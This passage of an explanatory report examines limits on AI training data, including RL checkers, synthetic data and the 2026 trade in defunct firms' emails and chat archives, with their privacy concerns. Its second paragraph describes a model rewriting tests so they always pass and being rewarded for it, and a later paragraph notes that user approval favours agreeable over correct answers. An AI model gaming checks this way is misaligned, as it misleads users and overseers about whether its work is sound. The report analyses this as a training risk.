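Self-play, the method behind the Go system that Amodei cited in 2024, doesn't fill the gap. Sutskever told Patel that it had interested him because it needs only computation, not data. But when models simply compete with each other, they learn a narrow set of skills, such as negotiation and strategy. He thought the idea survived in a different form, in which one model earns a reward for finding mistakes in another's work. That model can check prose or plans, but its judgments can be wrong.

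A faulty checker does more harm than a missing one, because training rewards whatever passes it. Suppose one of the 12 failed attempts at the bug had rewritten the tests so that they always pass. Then 5 of the 16 attempts would pass, for an average of about 0.31, and the cheat would receive +0.69, the same as each honest solution. The model would become more likely to cheat. If many checkers have gaps like this, more RL may produce models that score better but serve their users less faithfully.

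### Going beyond human data

Forethought says that once models match the best human work, they will have to construct better training examples themselves, because human work will no longer supply them. Below that level, developers can improve their data by filtering out poor text, hiring experts or building environments from software that people wrote. Forethought thinks models can go further, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, and because a model can produce better work by thinking for longer. But it expects each improvement to take more effort. It adds that data in many areas is already close to the human level, so if progress there has not slowed, the effect on progress is probably small.

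Models have also begun to solve open problems in mathematics. In his Davos interview with Kantrowitz, Hassabis welcomed their solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. These solutions don't show how much of the models' ability came from RL, from synthetic text or from mathematics that people had already written.

New ideas also come with little training data. Today's models understand the transformer, the network design they are built on, from millions of human-written posts, tutorials and programs. Forethought points out that a technique invented by AI would have no such collection, and models need so many examples that a few papers describing it would not be enough. Developers could have models generate the missing material, but Forethought notes that purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture with some human data, and there would be no human data for a technique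 that no person has used.

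## The case for and against private data

Sutskever said there was "but one internet", which leaves out everything people write elsewhere. OpenAI asked organisations for unpublished datasets as early as 2023, but the most prominent advocates of private data in 2025 came from outside the AI laboratories.

### Ellison and Raphael

Larry Ellison, co-founder and chief technology officer of the database company Oracle, told investors in late 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and xAI all train on the same public data. "So they're basically the same," he said, according to IBTimes UK's *Larry Ellison Says AI Race Will be Led by Those with Access*. He thought this was why models were becoming a commodity so quickly, and he expected future breakthroughs to come from private company data.

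Neema Raphael, chief data officer at the bank Goldman Sachs, made a similar argument in a podcast episode that Goldman Sachs (2025) recorded on 25 September. He said that AI had already run out of public training data, but that companies still held a great deal of data they had hardly used.

Ellison has a commercial interest in the argument. Oracle sells databases in which large companies keep their records, and it had just raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $35 billion to $50 billion. His premise is also too simple, because developers train on licensed text, generated text and their models' own scored attempts at tasks, all of which differ between laboratories.

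Ellison spoke about training in his October 2025 keynote, but Oracle's AI Data Platform, which he presented there, relies on retrieval and vector search, according to TechFinitive's *Oracle’s Larry Ellison outlines AI future built on secure access*. In vector search, software turns each passage in a company's files into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the user's question, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and gives them to the model to read. This may be very useful to a bank, but it gives the model's developer no training data, so it doesn't address the data wall.

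### How much private text there is

Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold about one quadrillion tokens and messaging apps such as WhatsApp hold about another quadrillion. They added these to a high estimate for the indexed web, also about a quadrillion, and concluded that the extra text would delay the data wall by about a year and a half.

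The delay is so short because demand multiplies every year. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, tripling the supply delays the data wall by log 3 / log 2.4 years, or about 1.3. Added to the median estimate for the indexed web, 510 trillion tokens, the same two quadrillion tokens would make the supply almost five times as large and delay the wall by 1.8 years.

They expected the real benefit to be smaller. Training on private messages would gravely violate the privacy of people who never expected it, and would probably lead to lawsuits. Social media posts are probably much worse training material than web pages. Rival companies own the platforms, so no developer is likely to get all the text for one training run. Even without the other problems, a developer with a quarter of the two quadrillion tokens would gain only six to nine months.

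This estimate covers what people write on platforms and in messaging apps. It leaves out the company records that Ellison and Raphael had in mind, and advocates of using those records point to their size. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said in 2024 that the bank JPMorgan held 150 petabytes of data, while OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on less than one petabyte.

But petabytes measure all stored data, not only text. At four bytes per token, 150 petabytes of plain text would be 37,500 trillion tokens, or twelve times what Villalobos and colleagues estimate for the whole web. No bank has written that much, so most of the 150 petabytes must be something else, such as transaction records, system logs, recordings and backup copies. Even web pages take up 10 to 20 times as many bytes as the plain text in them. If only a thousandth of JPMorgan's data were distinct, readable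 text, that would still be about 38 trillion tokens, slightly more than Alibaba used for Qwen3. The comparison doesn't show whether the true share is larger or smaller.

### Whether private text adds anything new

Private text may also be redundant. A bank's memos apply methods that textbooks, company filings and news reports already explain, so a model trained on those sources may gain little from the memos.

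Bloomberg, the financial information company, provided an early test of private data in 2023, when it trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared published results for BloombergGPT with those of general models and found that GPT-4 did better on most of the financial tasks. This is weak evidence that private data is redundant, because OpenAI had used far more computation on GPT-4 and most of Bloomberg's financial text came from web pages. The comparison shows that a strong general model can beat a specialist one, but it doesn't show how much GPT-4 would have gained from Bloomberg's archive.

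The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, tested that kind of gain more directly in 2025 with FlexOlmo. Each data owner trains a separate module on its own data and hands over the module instead of the data. The developer joins these modules to a model trained on public text, and can remove one later if its owner withdraws. Across 31 tasks, adding the modules improved on the public model by an average of 41% in relative terms. However, the researchers had assembled the seven "closed" datasets themselves to imitate private collections, and the public model was much smaller than commercial ones. A larger model trained on more of the web would probably gain less.

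Neither experiment used internal company emails, chat messages or task records, which AI developers have since started buying. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), no company has released tests comparing training on real workplace data with the alternatives.

### What AI developers bought in 2026

Forbes' *AI's New Training Data* (2026) brought the trade to wide attention in April. Shanna Johnson was closing cielo24, a transcription and captioning company, when she found she could sell 13 years of its emails, workplace chat messages from Slack and task-tracking tickets from Jira. SimpleClosure, a startup that helps other startups shut down, arranged the sale.

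Buyers also approach companies that are still in business. Eight days after the software company Warmly announced its sale to HubSpot, its chief executive, Max Greenwald, received an offer from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news service, says that he turned down this offer and several others. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) summarises emails in which brokers quote still higher sums to other companies.

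The largest known sale was of internal data from Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier that stopped flying in May 2026. Google outbid Mercor for the data in August. Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* that a bankruptcy judge approved the sale on 17 November.

| Company | Material | Price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| cielo24 | 13 years of messages, emails and task records | "Hundreds of thousands of dollars" | Sold |
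| Keelan Miskell's crypto startup | Code, and workspace data from Google, Notion, Figma and Slack | About $25,000 for the code and perhaps $15,000 for the rest | Sold, with part of the payment pending in October |
| Warmly | Chats, code history, documents and meeting transcripts | Up to $300,000 | Refused |
| Companies that brokers approached | Documents, emails, messages and tickets | $350,000 to $1.8 million | Offers only |
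| Spirit Airlines | About 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages | $10 million | Approved |

The trade is growing quickly from a small base. Futurism's *Whale Fall*, which draws on the Forbes report, credits SimpleClosure with nearly 100 deals that recovered a little over $1 million, or roughly $10,000 each. By October, MIT Technology Review reported more than 150 deals, with over $10 million expected to reach startups by the end of the year. Protege, another intermediary, had handled at least $100 million of data transactions by August, up from about $30 million a year earlier. In emails, some brokers mention more than $45 billion of spending on private data by AI laboratories, but they are trying to persuade companies to sell.

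These purchases contain very little text by the standards of pre-training. Even if Spirit's emails averaged 500 tokens and its Teams messages 50, which is probably generous, the archive would hold 75 billion tokens. Microsoft AI trained its model on about 450 times as much. SimpleClosure's *For data asset buyers* advertises "3B+" tokens analysed from about 100 companies, less than 0.01% of Microsoft AI's total. At the price Google paid per token, a training set as large as Microsoft AI's would cost about $4.5 billion. Nobody would sensibly pay that much just for more text, so the buyers must want something the web lacks.

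### Why buyers want work records

Public text mostly contains finished work. A company's records can also show how people did the work, including their false starts, questions to colleagues and corrections. 财联社 gives the example of an employee who can't log in to a website. The support ticket describes the problem, engineers discuss possible causes on Slack, an email gives the solution, and the code history shows what somebody changed. Forethought's distinction between quantity and coverage applies here, because a model may have been trained on thousands of explanations of login systems but no records of an office tracking down a fault in one.

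A developer could train a model on these records as text, teaching it to predict the next message. But buyers also use them to build RL environments. For the login fault, a developer would recreate the company's systems as they were when the ticket arrived, with the messages, files and code that the engineers had. The model would then try to solve the problem with the same tools. The checker could test whether the employee can now log in, and the engineers' solution would help the developer confirm that the test is fair. As with other RL tasks, one short record may produce far more training data than it contains.

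Real records also contain outdated files, contradictory instructions and off-topic conversations. Ali Ansari, chief executive of micro1, which sells simulated companies for AI agents to work in, told Forbes that this noise is needed to test models accurately. Surge AI also buys data for such simulations. Nick Heiner, who leads that work, told MIT Technology Review that one firm's Slack archive can be more valuable than all of another's messages, emails and calendars if its conversations are varied and in-depth. That would explain why prices depend so little on volume.

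Some buyers commission new records instead of waiting for a company to fail. In *Why Data Labeling Startups Are Paying HVAC Companies $150,000 For Data*, The Information describes a former investment banker named Hogle who works for a heating and air-conditioning firm with 14 employees. He gives micro1 tedious tasks from his job, such as processing invoices, filling out credit applications and running payroll, and ranks how well different models do them. The article explains that business customers still complain about models failing at simple office tasks, even as the models improve rapidly in mathematics and physics. Those gains evidently have not been enough to make models reliable at office work, which fits Sutskever's doubts about transfer.

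But a developer can build an RL environment without buying anyone's archive. Palazzolo's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* describes startups that hire doctors, lawyers and engineers and build imitations of applications such as Excel and Salesforce, a program for managing customers. Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending up to $1 billion on RL environments, according to TechSpot. The $1 billion would be 100 times the price of Spirit's data, which suggests that developers value finished environments much more than raw records, but doesn't show that real records make better environments than invented ones.

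### Why most companies don't sell

Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, said at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in October 2025 that established firms do not want to give AI developers data that would help a model automate the work those firms sell. Mercor instead paid former employees of banks, consultancies and law firms to write tasks and grading rules from their own experience. This gives developers some of a firm's expertise without its files, though the firm may object to that too.

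Much of the supply comes from failed companies, which have no business left to protect, and that may affect its quality. Futurism questions what models will learn from companies that went under, and CCW Digital raises the concern that they will pick up bad office habits. But a company can fail for lack of customers even though its engineers fix faults competently. The objection is strongest when a model simply imitates the messages. In an RL environment, a good checker rewards the right result whatever the original employees did, but one that treats the company's own decision as the right answer will reward its mistakes too.

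The most valuable records may therefore be the hardest to buy. Raphael is probably right that large companies have useful data lying idle, but they can use it through retrieval, or to adapt a model for themselves, without giving it to a developer that also serves their competitors.

### Training on users' chats

AI companies already hold one large private collection, their users' conversations. In August 2025 Anthropic replaced the opt-in policy that Amodei had described in 2023 with consumer terms that let it train on chats and coding sessions unless the user opted out. OpenAI already had an opt-out policy for training on consumers' ChatGPT conversations. Both companies exempted business customers by default, so they mostly could not train on large firms' documents and questions.

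Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day. That is about 46 trillion tokens a year, more than Microsoft AI's whole training set. Nearly all of it is synthetic data. Users write much less, but their messages may be more useful. They set problems that matter to them, point out mistakes, paste in error messages and sometimes report whether the answer worked. A developer can turn these exchanges into tasks and scores for RL, and a popular chatbot supplies new ones every day.

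But users' approval is an unreliable score, because people can prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. They also tell chatbots things they would not put in a work email. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) points out that few rules directly govern a chatbot that uses people's private details to influence them, so much depends on companies' own promises.

### Privacy and consent

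Employees wrote the messages now on sale, but their former employers decide whether to sell them. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor, told MIT Technology Review that employers should get workers' express consent, but that no US federal law bans these sales. The proceeds usually go to creditors and investors rather than to the employees. SpaceX, whose AI unit develops Grok, has discussed buying customer records from defunct startups. European law is stricter, and Constantin (2026) notes in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that a defunct company there cannot sell data it never had the right to sell.

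Sellers reply that they remove personal information first, as SimpleClosure does before licensing a dataset. Spirit's flight attendants won more detailed protection after their union went to court and 121 federal lawmakers criticised the sale. Google agreed to exclude health information, drug and alcohol test results, disciplinary records and identity documents. It also promised not to try to identify anyone, and accepted a review by an independent assessor chosen with the union. The union withdrew its objection on 9 November.

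Reports conflict on whether the sale includes passenger data. *公司倒闭后，如何靠卖员工数据赚钱* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, said in August that the sale left out passenger files and frequent-flyer information. Broderick (2026), in *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training*, reports that officials say the sale includes booking and frequent-flyer information.

Critics doubt that removing names is enough to protect privacy. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which filed a brief supporting the flight attendants, told WIRED it was "not clear that anonymizing can fully get rid of privacy issues", as quoted in EPIC's *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that someone always finds a way to connect the details when people copy, license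 or breach a dataset like Spirit's.

The details that make work records useful also make them hard to anonymise. Records used to teach an agent how an office works need to show, for example, that the same person approved a payment on Monday and questioned it on Friday. A seller can replace her name with the same invented one throughout, but her job, dates of leave and projects may still identify her to anyone who knew the company. Removing those details as well would protect her better, but it would also remove much of what the buyer paid for.
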